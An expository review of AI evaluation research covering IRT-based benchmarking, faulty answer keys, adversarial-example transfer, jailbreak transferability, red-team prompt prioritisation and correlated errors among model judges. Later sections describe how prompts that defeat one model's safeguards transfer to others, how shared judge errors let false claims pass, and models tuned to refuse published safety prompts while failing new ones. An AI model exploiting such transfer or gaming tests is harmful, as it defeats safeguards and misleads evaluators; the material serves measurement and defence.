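| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| tinyBenchmarks, combined method | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
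| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

When the new models resembled the known ones, most methods beat the plain average of a random sample. One of the best and simplest methods takes a random sample of items and uses regression on the known models' results to learn how scores on those items relate to the full score. Repeating this 10,000 times and keeping the most promising sample lowered the error only from 2.9 to 2.7 points. Carefully selecting a fixed set of items therefore seems to matter much less than how one uses the results.

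With stronger models, the same regression was off by 13.6 points, about three times as much as the plain average. Running more items hardly helped. A larger sample improves the plain average because its error is mostly chance, but the regression relies on a relationship that holds among weak models and not among strong ones. The two methods from tinyBenchmarks had much smaller errors, 4.7 and 5.1 points, though neither beat a random sample. They probably did better than the regression because IRT assumes a fixed form for the link between ability and success, which allows some extrapolation beyond the known models.

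Only AIPW, short for augmented inverse propensity weighting, beat the random sample on average in both settings. It uses the known models' results to correct for an unlucky sample instead of replacing the sample. A regression predicts the new model's result on every item from how the known models did on it, and the estimate is then

score on the sample + (share of items not run) × (average prediction for those items − average prediction for the sample)

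Suppose a model answers 50 randomly chosen items from a 1,000-item test and gets 80% right. The regression predicts an average of 78% on those 50 and 74% on the other 950, which suggests that the sample was a little too easy. The corrected estimate is 0.80 + 0.95 × (0.74 − 0.78), or 76.2%. If the predictions are worthless, the correction averages about zero, so the estimate is on average about the same as one from an ordinary random sample.

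AIPW reduces the typical error more when the predicted results correlate more strongly with the actual ones. With a small sample from a large test, a correlation of 0.5 can reduce the error by about 13%, and a correlation of 0.7 by nearly 30%. Zhang and colleagues measured reductions of 12.6% for stronger models and 30.4% for models chosen at random, so the known models' results seem to have predicted those of randomly chosen models substantially better than those of stronger ones. They also found that nearly every method did worse on models that had low error consistency with the known ones.

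They conclude that a tester may do as well by doubling the random sample. Their averages don't support their further claim that this beat every other method even among similar models. A random sample of 100 items was off by 3.3 points, while the best method was off by 2.7 with 50. Doubling the sample is still sensible when the new model may be stronger than the old ones, because it assumes nothing about how similar they are.

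None of the 11 methods chose items adaptively, so the study doesn't directly test Fluid Benchmarking. An adaptive test would give a strong model harder items, which should help as long as there are enough of them. But Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that items every calibration model failed can't be ranked against each other, because they all get essentially the same maximum difficulty. A new model that is better than all the calibration models quickly reaches these items. They recommend refitting the IRT model regularly with results from newer models.

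There may also be too few hard items to move on to. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0 on the ability scale, while the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, were well above 3.0. An item with a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty two units below a model's ability provides about 0.10 units of information, less than a fifth of the most it can provide.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimated the difficulty of every item in 25 tests and found that many tests had no items across large stretches of the difficulty scale. They prove that if a model improves only within such a gap, no amount of repeated testing is certain to reveal the improvement. The item response theory (IRT) model they used to estimate difficulty rules out this worst case. AI models don't always follow IRT, so the gaps may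 still matter, but a wide gap doesn't by itself mean that a test will miss progress.

### Predicting the score on a whole test

Some researchers predict a new model's results on tests it has not taken. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 tests in a table with 23% of its cells filled. Two numbers per model accounted for over 90% of the variation in the parts of the table with no missing scores. Their method, BenchPress, uses this pattern to predict the missing scores. When they hid known scores and used BenchPress to predict them, the median error was 4.6 points.

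BenchPress also predicted scores for 27 newer models, using only data from models released earlier. Its median error was 9.2 points with one known score for the new model, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Part of this improvement comes from the scoring rule, which counts every known score as a prediction with zero error, so these results conflict less than they seem to with the poor results for stronger models above. If a model has 25 scores and the method sees ten, the median over all 25 is only the third smallest of the 15 real errors. The scoring rule has less effect on the figure for one known score, but an error of 9 points is too large to separate most competing models.

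These predictions are more useful for ranking models that differ clearly. In a separate test on hidden scores, BenchPress ranked 92% of pairs of models correctly when their true scores were at least five points apart. A developer could use it to decide which tests are worth running. It is less suited to safety work, where a model's average score may matter less than which items it fails, and where a fault may be new. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that running a test can still show where a model fails and how it handles new kinds of data.

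Most methods that work from individual items need all the known models to have answered the same questions, but often they haven't. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, avoid this requirement by comparing the text of models' answers to similar questions. They place models with similar answers near one another on a map and predict a new model's score from its neighbours' scores. On 18 tasks with 93 models, their method had an average error of 14 points when given one question per task, compared with 29 for the plain score on that question. With eight questions per task, the plain score was better, with an error of 9 points against 11. Combining several predictors reduced the error to 7. IRT was off by about 34 points in both cases, so it seems a poor choice when each model has answered only a few questions.

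The proofs behind this method assume that the new model is drawn at random from the same population as the known ones. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this assumption matters a great deal when the new model is the strongest yet.

### Difficulty for which models, and in which language

A new model can differ from the models used for calibration in which questions it fails, as well as in overall ability. In the invented matrix near the start, only developer A's models fail item 3. A test designer who calibrated on those models alone would rate the item as very hard, and an adaptive test would reserve it for the strongest models, even though it might be one of the easier questions for other developers' models.

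Adding more models from the same family does little to improve an estimate of how hard an item is for models in general. Suppose 20 calibration models share a family, and their results on an item have a correlation of 0.3 after accounting for ability. The share that fail the item is then about as precise an estimate as one from three unrelated models, since 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 3. However many models from the family are added, the estimate converges on the item's difficulty for that family. Standard IRT software doesn't detect these problems because it treats models' results as independent once ability is accounted for.

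For most of the tests, Sun and colleagues used 12 models with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, and they found that leaving out any one model changed little. Leaving out a whole family at a time would be a stronger check, because other models in the same family can make up for a single missing one.

Translation can shift difficulty too. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) used results from just over 100 small models to fit a separate IRT model to each language version of two tests, MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and a seven-language version of MMLU. Because models do worse in some languages overall, the study aligned each language's scale with the English one using the quarter of items whose difficulty changed least across languages. It then tested whether translation made any of the remaining items unusually hard or easy.

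On average, 48% of the MGSM items tested and 32% of the MMLU items shifted in difficulty. The share reached 69% for MMLU in Swahili. The aligning items, a quarter of the test, were chosen to be stable, so the share of the whole test that shifted is probably lower, around 36% for MGSM if none of those items shifted. The study doesn't establish why the items shifted. A poor translation could make a problem harder for anyone, while limited training data on a topic in one language would make it harder only for models.

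Difficulty carried over between languages much better than discrimination did. On a scale where 1 means that all languages rank the items identically, agreement on MGSM was about 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination. This is a problem for adaptive tests that select items by Fisher information, which depends on the square of the discrimination. When the study chose half the MMLU items in one language and used them to rank new models in another, the correlation with the full ranking was 0.88 when the statistical model used difficulty alone and 0.78 when it also used discrimination. On MGSM, all versions reached at least 0.95, but a random half of the items in the same language already reached about 0.96, so any selection method had little room to improve the ranking.

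### Finding wrong answer keys

A question that strong models fail more often than weak ones may have a wrong answer key. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this pattern to search for faulty questions. They collected results from 114 models on 20,986 questions in seven tests. Some tests consist of factual questions, and others require choosing the best of several responses to a request.

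They used an IRT formula with a ceiling d and a floor c:

P(model matches the key) = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

They fitted this formula to each item twice, with d fixed at 1 and then at 0. Setting d = 1 assumes that very able models almost always match the key, while d = 0 assumes that they almost never do. The suspicion score is how much better the formula fits with d = 0 than with d = 1. A merely hard question still fits better with d = 1, as long as the best models do better on it than the rest.

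The score was positive for 874 items, about 5% of those in the fit. To check them, Land and Bikel gave GPT-5.4 the arguments that strong models had made for and against each key. It labeled 81% of the 874 as having a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the items the method had not flagged. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong key, not counting the ambiguous ones. At these rates, the method found about 710 faulty or ambiguous items and missed roughly 550.

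These percentages measure agreement with GPT-5.4, not with experts. Land and Bikel reviewed by hand every item that scored above 0.05, except those in GPQA, the graduate science test. They found that GPT-5.4 sometimes agreed with the answer key when the item was ambiguous. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models barely changed the ranking of items, but that can't correct for mistakes it shares with the other strong models.

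Hofmann and colleagues checked their method, Fluid Benchmarking, on a version of MMLU in which human reviewers had marked the faulty questions. A random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 marked questions on average, and a set chosen by Fluid Benchmarking contained 0.01. The method avoids questions with low discrimination, which often have wrong answer keys, so it leaves out faulty questions even though it isn't designed to detect errors.

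Many faults came from copying. Land and Bikel trace one to a calculus problem about how far a hawk's dropped prey travels. The correct answer is 209.1 metres, but the multiple-choice version in MMLU-Pro marks 198.7 as correct. JudgeBench, a test for model judges, reused the faulty key, so judges lost credit for rejecting a wrong answer. Other faults came from the rules used to build a test. One set always pairs a short correct response with a long flawed one, and some of the short responses leave out what the user asked for. The method flagged 32% of that set.

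Items that every model fails need separate treatment, because identical results from every model give IRT no information about them. Land and Bikel found 27 items on which all 108 of their general-purpose language models disagreed with the answer key. They inspected each one and judged that 22 had a wrong key and the other five had no single best answer. But most of these items were choices between two responses, so at least one model would almost always get a sound question right by luck. On free-response tests, models can all fail a sound question, so discarding every item that all models fail would throw out many good ones.

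The audit works less well with fewer models. When Land and Bikel cut the panel to 29 models, the share of the top 100 items with wrong answer keys fell from 98% to 90%, and with seven models it was 71%. A much simpler method counts how often the ten strongest models miss an item. With the full panel, it reached 91.5% for the top 200 items, which may well be enough for a first look at a test.

The hardest case for this audit is a question on which strong models share a false belief. Weak models guess and strong models agree on a tempting wrong answer, which produces the same results as a wrong answer key. This pattern seems to explain the six questions that the audit flagged among the 165 GPQA questions in the fit. Land and Bikel counted all six keys as correct because they lacked the expertise to judge. If a test maker changed such keys to match the models, the test would lose the questions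 that reveal the shared false belief. A subject expert should therefore judge flagged questions, rather than agreement among models.

Known faults are also useful for checking models, because a model that often agrees with wrong answer keys may have seen them in training. One reward model, which scores responses during the training of other models, matched the flagged keys on 78% of the preference items, compared with 38% for similar models. The test may have leaked into its training data, or its developer may have tuned it closely to such tests, but the results don't show which.

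### Tests made of questions that models failed

Test makers also use models' results when building a test, by throwing out questions that current models can answer. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions from 2025, rejected submissions that leading models of the time got right. HellaSwag used an earlier technique called adversarial filtering, which generates many wrong answers by machine and keeps those that are hard for a model to tell from the right one. GSM-MC, a multiple-choice version of a school mathematics test, takes its wrong options from mistakes that 60 open models made.

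Filtering keeps a test difficult for a while, but it makes the scores unfair to the models used for it. Suppose models A and B each fail 300 of 1,000 draft questions, including 200 that both fail. Their error correlation is 0.52, close to what Chen measured in mathematics. If the test maker keeps only the 300 questions that A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 33%. A relative of A that also failed 300 drafts, 240 of them in common with A, scores 20%. All three models did equally well on the drafts, so their scores now differ only because they share different numbers of failures with A.

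Some of the filtering model's disadvantage is bad luck, which disappears if it answers the questions again. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half the drafts and a 30% chance on the other half. It fails 40 of every 100 drafts, and on a second attempt it gets 37.5% of those right. Another model with the same chances on each question, and errors otherwise unrelated to the first model's, also scores 37.5% on them. So before comparing the filtering model with others, a tester should run it again. If it still scores below models that did equally well on the unfiltered drafts, the filter has probably selected for its particular weaknesses.

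Filtering also raises the share of faulty questions, since a model that knows the right answer will fail a question with a wrong answer key. Suppose 3% of 1,000 draft questions have wrong keys and a model answers 80% of the sound ones correctly. It fails 194 sound questions and all 30 faulty ones, so 13% of the filtered test is faulty. If the test maker keeps only questions that five such models all fail, and they all fail 5% of the sound ones, 38% of the test is faulty. If the five models had failed independently, the filter would have kept fewer than one sound question. A strict filter can find hard questions only because models tend to fail the same ones, but the stricter the filter, the more expert checking the remaining questions need.

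A filtered test may not stay difficult. Zhou and colleagues found that strong models now solve most of HellaSwag. A filtered test can still be informative about later models, whose results weren't used to choose the questions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the five tests that best predicted a model's other scores, and their procedure picked Humanity's Last Exam second. However, they chose and scored the five tests on the same data.

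A test maker can limit the bias by filtering with models from several families and keeping a random sample of the unfiltered drafts. Comparing how the models rank on the sample and on the filtered test shows how much the filter changed the ranking. A collection of prompts that made one model misbehave needs the same precautions, because a second model may look safer on it only because it has different weaknesses.

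## Adversarial inputs and safety prompts that defeat many models

Some test makers filter questions to keep those that a model already fails. Researchers can also create failures by altering an input until the model gets it wrong. They call the altered input an adversarial example, and it is usually an image changed so slightly that a person still sees the same object. An adversarial example transfers when it fools a model other than the one it was built to fool.

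Most of what is known about transfer comes from image classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the first results in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which introduced the term "adversarial examples" and measured transfer on small pictures of handwritten digits. They split the training pictures in half and trained two networks of different sizes on one half and a third network on the other. They then altered test pictures just enough to fool the first network every time.

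| Test pictures | Errors of the second network (same half) | Errors of the third network (other half) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| With random noise of the same size | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Altered to fool the first network | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same alterations, enlarged | 98% | 43% |

With the smallest alterations, about 0.06 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, hardly any pictures fooled the network trained on other data. Far more did when the alterations were enlarged to 0.1, though random noise of that size caused only 2.7% errors.

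In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) explain why the size of an alteration matters so much. They measured how far they had to alter an image of a digit to reach the boundary where a network changed its answer. In the direction that fooled the first network fastest, that distance averaged 1.64 units, and a second network's boundary was about 0.32 units from the first's. An alteration that barely crosses the first boundary may stop short of the second, but their alterations of 5 units usually crossed both.

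### Easy images that become hard

Transfer differs from the shared difficulty described in earlier sections because the original image may be easy. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) used 100 ImageNet photographs that all five of its networks classified correctly, so each photograph had a difficulty of 0 for that group. Depending on the pair of networks, 61% to 95% of the photographs altered to fool one network also fooled the other, and random noise fooled them far less often. An altered photograph is in effect a new item, and its difficulty is a poor guide to the original's.

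Measurements of transfer therefore have to exclude images that the second model misclassifies even without the alteration. Tramèr and colleagues count an image only if both models classified the original correctly and the first model misclassified the altered version. Without that rule, about a third of the 5.9% in the table above could be ordinary errors.

In Liu and colleagues' results, altered photographs fooled models from a different family about as often as models from the same family. Photographs altered to fool VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 83% of the time, compared with 79% and 82% for photographs altered to fool two other ResNets.

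However, when Liu and colleagues altered photographs to produce a wrong label chosen in advance, the first network gave that label every time, and the others gave it for at most 4% of the photographs. Someone comparing the first network's answers with another's would have seen a disagreement in at least 96% of cases, even where both were wrong. This check became less reliable when the researchers altered photographs to fool four networks at once. The fifth network then gave the chosen label for 11% to 46% of them, depending on the network. When any wrong label counted, such photographs fooled the fifth network at least 94% of the time. An input that already defeats several models is thus much more likely to defeat another than an input that defeats a single model.

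### Predictive but fragile features

Why should networks trained separately have the same weak spots? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the weak spots come from real patterns in the data. A feature, in their sense, is any function f that turns an image x into a number. For a task with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, they define two properties:

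- f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, so that the feature tends to point to the right class
- f is robust if this average stays above zero even after the worst small change to each image

Some features are useful but not robust, perhaps faint textures that people don't notice but that help tell cats from dogs. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, so the network learns these fragile features along with ears and tails. A small change to an image can make them indicate the wrong label, and the same change fools other networks because they have learned many of the same fragile features.

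The experiment behind this account works as follows:

1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and alter it slightly so that an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
2. Label the altered image "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
3. Do the same for the whole training set, and train a new network on the result.
4. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered images with their correct labels.

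To a person, every image in this training set has the wrong label. When the new labels were chosen at random, the new network still classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, each class always received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible object would have been wrong on every test image. A network trained on this version still reached 43.7%. A network should learn nothing useful from meaningless noise, so the fragile patterns that made a dog look like a cat to the first network must also occur in real pictures of cats.

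Ilyas and colleagues then linked this to transfer by training five architectures on the relabelled images. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by images built against the original network. Five architectures is a small sample, and a general difference in quality between them might produce the same pattern. They also cite stronger evidence from another researcher, who deliberately built adversarial examples that did not transfer. Networks trained on those examples learned little about ordinary images. So there seem to be at least two kinds of adversarial example, those that exploit patterns any network may pick up from the data and those that exploit a quirk of one network.

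### When transfer fails

If shared features cause transfer, models that learn different features should not be fooled by the same alterations, even on the same task. Tramèr and colleagues built such a case by training a linear model and a more flexible quadratic model to tell threes from sevens. At first, more than 60% of the alterations transferred between the models. They then added a marker to two pixels in the centre of each image, with opposite signs in every three and the same sign in every seven. A linear model can't use this relation, but a quadratic model can use it to tell the digits apart perfectly. Both models remained easy to fool, but the changes that fooled one did not fool the other.

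In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) argue that networks are vulnerable because of how they store what they have learned. A network usually represents more features than it has dimensions to keep them apart, so changing one feature also changes others. For example, an alteration that makes a truck look like a car to the network may also raise the score for "ship" and lower the score for "horse". The researchers trained networks on an artificial task, using one design and varying only the random seed. When the inputs were unrelated to one another, each network packed its features differently, and 5% of alterations transferred between networks. When the inputs were linked in pairs, 33% transferred. When a single pattern tied all the inputs together, every network had to pack its features in nearly the same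 way, and 98% transferred. The structure of the data therefore produced the shared failures, which a common design and task were not enough to cause. This fits what Ilyas and colleagues found, although the two accounts disagree on what makes a feature fragile.

Transfer also depends on whether an attack changes the image or the network's internal representation of it. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, trained ten copies of ResNet-18 that differed only in their random seed. Changes to the pixels worked nearly as well on other copies as on the ones they were built for. Changes to the internal representation mostly failed on other copies, because two networks can compute the same function with differently rotated representations. If the rotation is random and the representation has 512 dimensions, the best internal change against one network has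 an effect on the other that is on average about 3.5% as large, and is as likely to help that network as to harm it. Models can therefore fail on the same inputs even when their internal representations differ.

Recent papers disagree about whether the usual tests overstate transfer. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) argues that they do for ordinary classifiers, because the tests let each pixel change by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels and count any wrong answer as a success. Changes that large can degrade an image for any network. Transfer almost disappeared when the limit was 4 levels and the attack had to produce a specific wrong label chosen in advance.

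Adversarial training hardens a network against altered images by including such images in its training. But *Defense That Attacks* (2025), which covers 36 models, found that images built against hardened networks transfer better than images built against ordinary ones. It used the larger limit of 16, so general damage to the images may explain some of the effect. However, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found shared weaknesses among hardened classifiers even at the limit of 4. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) estimates that attackers who can also build images against a defended network reduce accuracy 3.7 times as much on CIFAR-10, and about twice as much on ImageNet, as attackers limited to undefended networks. The usual tests may thus overstate transfer between ordinary networks and understate the transfer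 attackers can achieve by using hardened ones. Hardening may remove the weaknesses specific to one network and leave the common ones, much as the faults left in reliable programs tend to be those that many programmers make.

These are all average rates. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites a 2021 study in which Katzir and Elovici concluded that it is nearly impossible to predict whether a particular image will fool an unseen model. A tester can expect many of a hundred altered images to fool the next model without knowing which ones will.

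### Ranking models with fewer safety prompts

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied 20 open language models. They found that a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards is more likely to defeat another's if it works strongly on the first and if the two models represent ordinary prompts similarly.

Records of many models' responses to the same safety prompts can also reduce the number of prompts needed to test other models. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied adaptive testing to six safety tests. Adaptive testing picks each item according to the model's earlier results. They scored safe responses 1 and unsafe responses 0, so a difficult item is a prompt to which most models respond unsafely. They set aside ten models at random, fitted the two-parameter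 IRT model to the others' responses, and tested the ten on a small number of chosen items. They measured success by the rank correlation between the resulting order of the ten models and their order on the full test, averaged over 70 to 100 random splits.

| Test | Content | Models | Items | Items needed for a correlation of 0.90 | Correlation with as many random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
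| AIR-Bench 2024 | Prompts in 314 risk categories | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | Dialogues in which people tried to elicit harm | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | Direct harmful requests | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Short prompts in five areas of harm | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP, biology part | Multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
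| SafetyBench | Multiple-choice safety questions | 29 | 11,435 | Not reached with 3,000 | 0.97 |

Wherever adaptive testing reached 0.90, it needed at least 80% fewer items than the full test, and 99.9% fewer on AIR-Bench. Spagliardi and colleagues also chose fixed sets of items that a tester can give to every model, which reduced the number of items by nearly as much.

Much of the saving comes from redundancy in the tests and doesn't depend on IRT. On AIR-Bench, 38 random prompts gave a correlation of 0.93, a saving of more than 99%. On HarmBench, random prompts did as well as chosen ones, and on SafetyBench they did much better, reaching 0.90 with about 556 items. Only 19 models were left to calibrate more than 11,000 SafetyBench items, which may be too few, although adaptive testing worked on the biology questions with the same number of models.

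A short test with a correlation of 0.90 can also make errors that matter. If it ranks the safest of ten models fourth but orders the others correctly, the correlation is still 0.93. Because Spagliardi and colleagues held out models at random, the calibration set probably contained close relatives of many of the held-out models. Zhang and colleagues' results on ordinary tests suggest that a new model unlike the earlier ones would be harder to rank.

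The method separated models whose raw scores were close to the maximum. On the Anthropic Red Team dialogues, 67 of the 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Two models with scores of 0.957 and 0.999 were almost five units apart, but their failure counts already differed clearly, at 43 unsafe responses and one. On all six tests, the order by ability matched the order by raw score almost exactly, with correlations of at least 0.97. The ability scale spreads out the top of the ranking, but it is based on the same few failures, and no scale can reliably separate a model that failed one prompt from a model that failed two.

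The ranking measures different things on different tests. On the biology questions, a wrong answer counts as safe, so the model ranked safest may just know the least biology. Spagliardi and colleagues also acknowledge that safety may not be a single ability. Stewart and colleagues' analysis of HarmBench supports that possibility, since separate scales for different kinds of request predicted results better than a single scale did.

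### What a red team can use

A developer could use a short test of this kind to check whether each new version of a model is less safe overall than the last, and so decide where a red team should focus. The test can't find new failures, because all its prompts come from an existing collection and it is meant to rank models.

That aim even conflicts with red-teaming. Before choosing their fixed sets, Spagliardi and colleagues removed every item whose variance across models was 0.01 or less. If a share p of the models respond safely, the variance is p(1 − p). With 77 models, a single model that differs from the rest gives a variance of 0.013, so the rule removes only prompts that all the models passed or all failed. Prompts that almost all models fail remain, but they are seldom chosen because they do little to rank typical models. A prompt that 76 of 77 models fail has about a twentieth of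 the variance of one that splits them evenly. Yet that prompt may be the most valuable one in the collection for a red team, since the next model will probably fail it too.

An adaptive test moves on to such prompts if a model keeps passing easier ones, so it is better suited to red-teaming very safe models than average ones. A simpler remedy is for the red team to take the same response matrix, sort the prompts by the share of models that failed them, and work from highest to lowest. It should keep the prompts that every model failed, after checking by hand that the responses are harmful.

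Another weakness of public prompts is that developers can train models on them. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that the IRT estimates hold only for the group of models used to produce them, and training on the published prompts can take a model outside that group. Suppose a model has learned to refuse all the published prompts but would respond unsafely to 20% of new ones. In an adaptive test, it would pass harder and harder published prompts, and its estimated ability would be very high. Giving it every published prompt would be just as misleading. Testing it on new prompts of the same kind, kept private, would reveal the problem.

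Testing a model first on prompts that defeated other models is still a sound way to begin. If the 1,000 items in the earlier example are prompts, the first model's 100 failures include 55 of the second model's 100. The other 45 are among the 900 prompts that the first model passed, and the second model fails only one in 20 of those. A red team that stops after the first 100 prompts therefore misses nearly half of the second model's failures. That share might be smaller among capable models because their errors converge, but the evidence for this convergence comes mostly from tests of knowledge and reasoning.

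With enough time for 200 prompts, the team could run the 100 known failures and 100 random prompts from the rest. It would find about 60 failures, compared with 20 from 200 random prompts. The random half would also give a rough estimate of how common the second model's own faults are. Five failures in those 100 prompts would be compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%, or roughly 15 to 100 of the 900 prompts.

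Even the random half can reveal only faults that some prompt in the collection triggers. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiment, the quadratic model failed when the sign of one or both marker pixels changed in the right way, and no image built against the linear model would have tested that. Finding such a fault requires searching for inputs that make the new model fail.

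## Experiments with several models judging the same claims

A large red-teaming search produces more responses than people can read, so developers often have model judges grade them, sometimes using two judges, as in the HarmBench matrix. If both judges make the same mistakes, their agreement makes developers more confident in a grade without providing much more evidence that it is correct.

### False agreement

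False agreement occurs when two models both accept the same false claim. A system that refers only disagreements to a person will miss it. Gorbett and colleagues apply the formula for joint failures to this case:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each judge accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors on those claims. The p₁p₂ term is the rate at which independent judges would both accept a false claim, and the rest comes from the correlation.

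| Error rate of each judge | ρ | Independent part | Correlated part | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 4.0% | 5.8% | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 4.0% | 4.2% | 8.2% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 1.0% | 3.2% | 4.2% |

Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 removes about a sixth of the false agreement. Halving both models' error rates removes more than half, because it reduces both the shared errors expected by chance and the additional ones due to correlation.

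How strongly agreement between judges supports a claim also depends on how many of the claims are false. Suppose half of them are, and each judge is wrong 20% of the time on true and false claims alike. Then 20% of the claims that one judge accepts are false, compared with 6% of those that two independent judges both accept. If the two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.36, the figure is 12%, so adding the second judge lowers the share of false claims by a little over half as much as it would if the judges were independent.

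Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement among 15 open models from five families, ranging in size from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets, on subjects including simple arithmetic, popular misconceptions and film reviews. The researchers recorded each model's yes-or-no answers and also trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a claim is true.

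With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%, although error correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26. With another type, false agreement was slightly higher across families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Two of the families contain a single, relatively inaccurate model, which can only appear in cross-family pairs and makes those pairs look worse. Without those two models, pairing across families still reduced false agreement by about one percentage point with the first type of probe, but gave no benefit with the second. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer learns more from measuring a particular pair than from knowing who made the models.

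Accuracy made a larger difference. When adjusted to accept claims as often as the probes did, the models' own answers produced 13.3% false agreement, compared with 9.1% for the first type of probe. Nearly all of the drop came from the independent part, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the correlated part fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. Even with probes, disagreement exposed only about 40% of the more accurate judge's errors.

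These models judged fixed claims from existing datasets and answered immediately, with any reasoning mode switched off. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors may correlate more when one model checks text that another wrote, but they did not test this.

### Shared errors that contradictions reveal

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect part of it without that knowledge. They pair each claim with its opposite, for instance that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger, and ask each model about the two separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs on which this happens is therefore a minimum for their rate of false agreement.

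The test misses consistent errors. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both also accept the true claim, so the test certifies a minimum of 6% false agreement. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true claim, and the test doesn't count them. If both models reject it, their answers look the same as a confident, correct verdict. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no analysis of the same verdicts can raise this minimum without extra assumptions, because swapping which claim is true would leave every verdict unchanged.

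How much false agreement the test catches depends on the judge. It certified between 30% and 78% of the false agreement with the adjusted answers, depending on the dataset, and between 5% and 77% with probes. The probes were trained on both claims of each pair, which probably made them more consistent without removing all their errors. The test is therefore likely to become less informative if a developer trains a judge to avoid contradictions. The test also needs pairs of true opposites, because accepting both claims is not evidence of an error if both can be true.

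The minimum does not identify most of the false claims, so Gorbett and colleagues also tried to rank the claims that two probes both accepted. One method, which needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes, ranks a claim higher the closer the less confident probe was to undecided. In the top tenth, 23% of the claims were false, compared with 10% of all jointly accepted claims. A detector trained to recognise false agreement worked well on the dataset it was trained on but much less well on others.

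Combining the internal activity of both models gave no better ranking than using the better model alone. A more accurate truth probe worked best. So one good judge seems more useful for finding shared errors than a comparison of two mediocre ones.

### Nine judges and about two votes

Developers who distrust a single judge often use a panel and take the majority vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent evidence such a panel provides. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In two of the tests, MNLI and SNLI, they read a pair of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. In a third, AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. One hundred people had labeled each item, and the most common label counted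 as correct.

Kohli used a formula from survey statistics for the effective number of votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ̄)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ̄ is the average error correlation between pairs of them. The formula follows from how averaging reduces variance. Averaging k independent measurements divides the variance by k, but averaging correlated ones divides it only by the smaller factor that the formula gives. On MNLI, ρ̄ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

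Kohli also simulated what a majority vote would achieve if the judges kept their individual error patterns but made their errors independently.

| Test | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single judge | Simulated independent vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (choosing the better of two responses) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

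The panel barely matched its best member on MNLI and did worse on the other three tests. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

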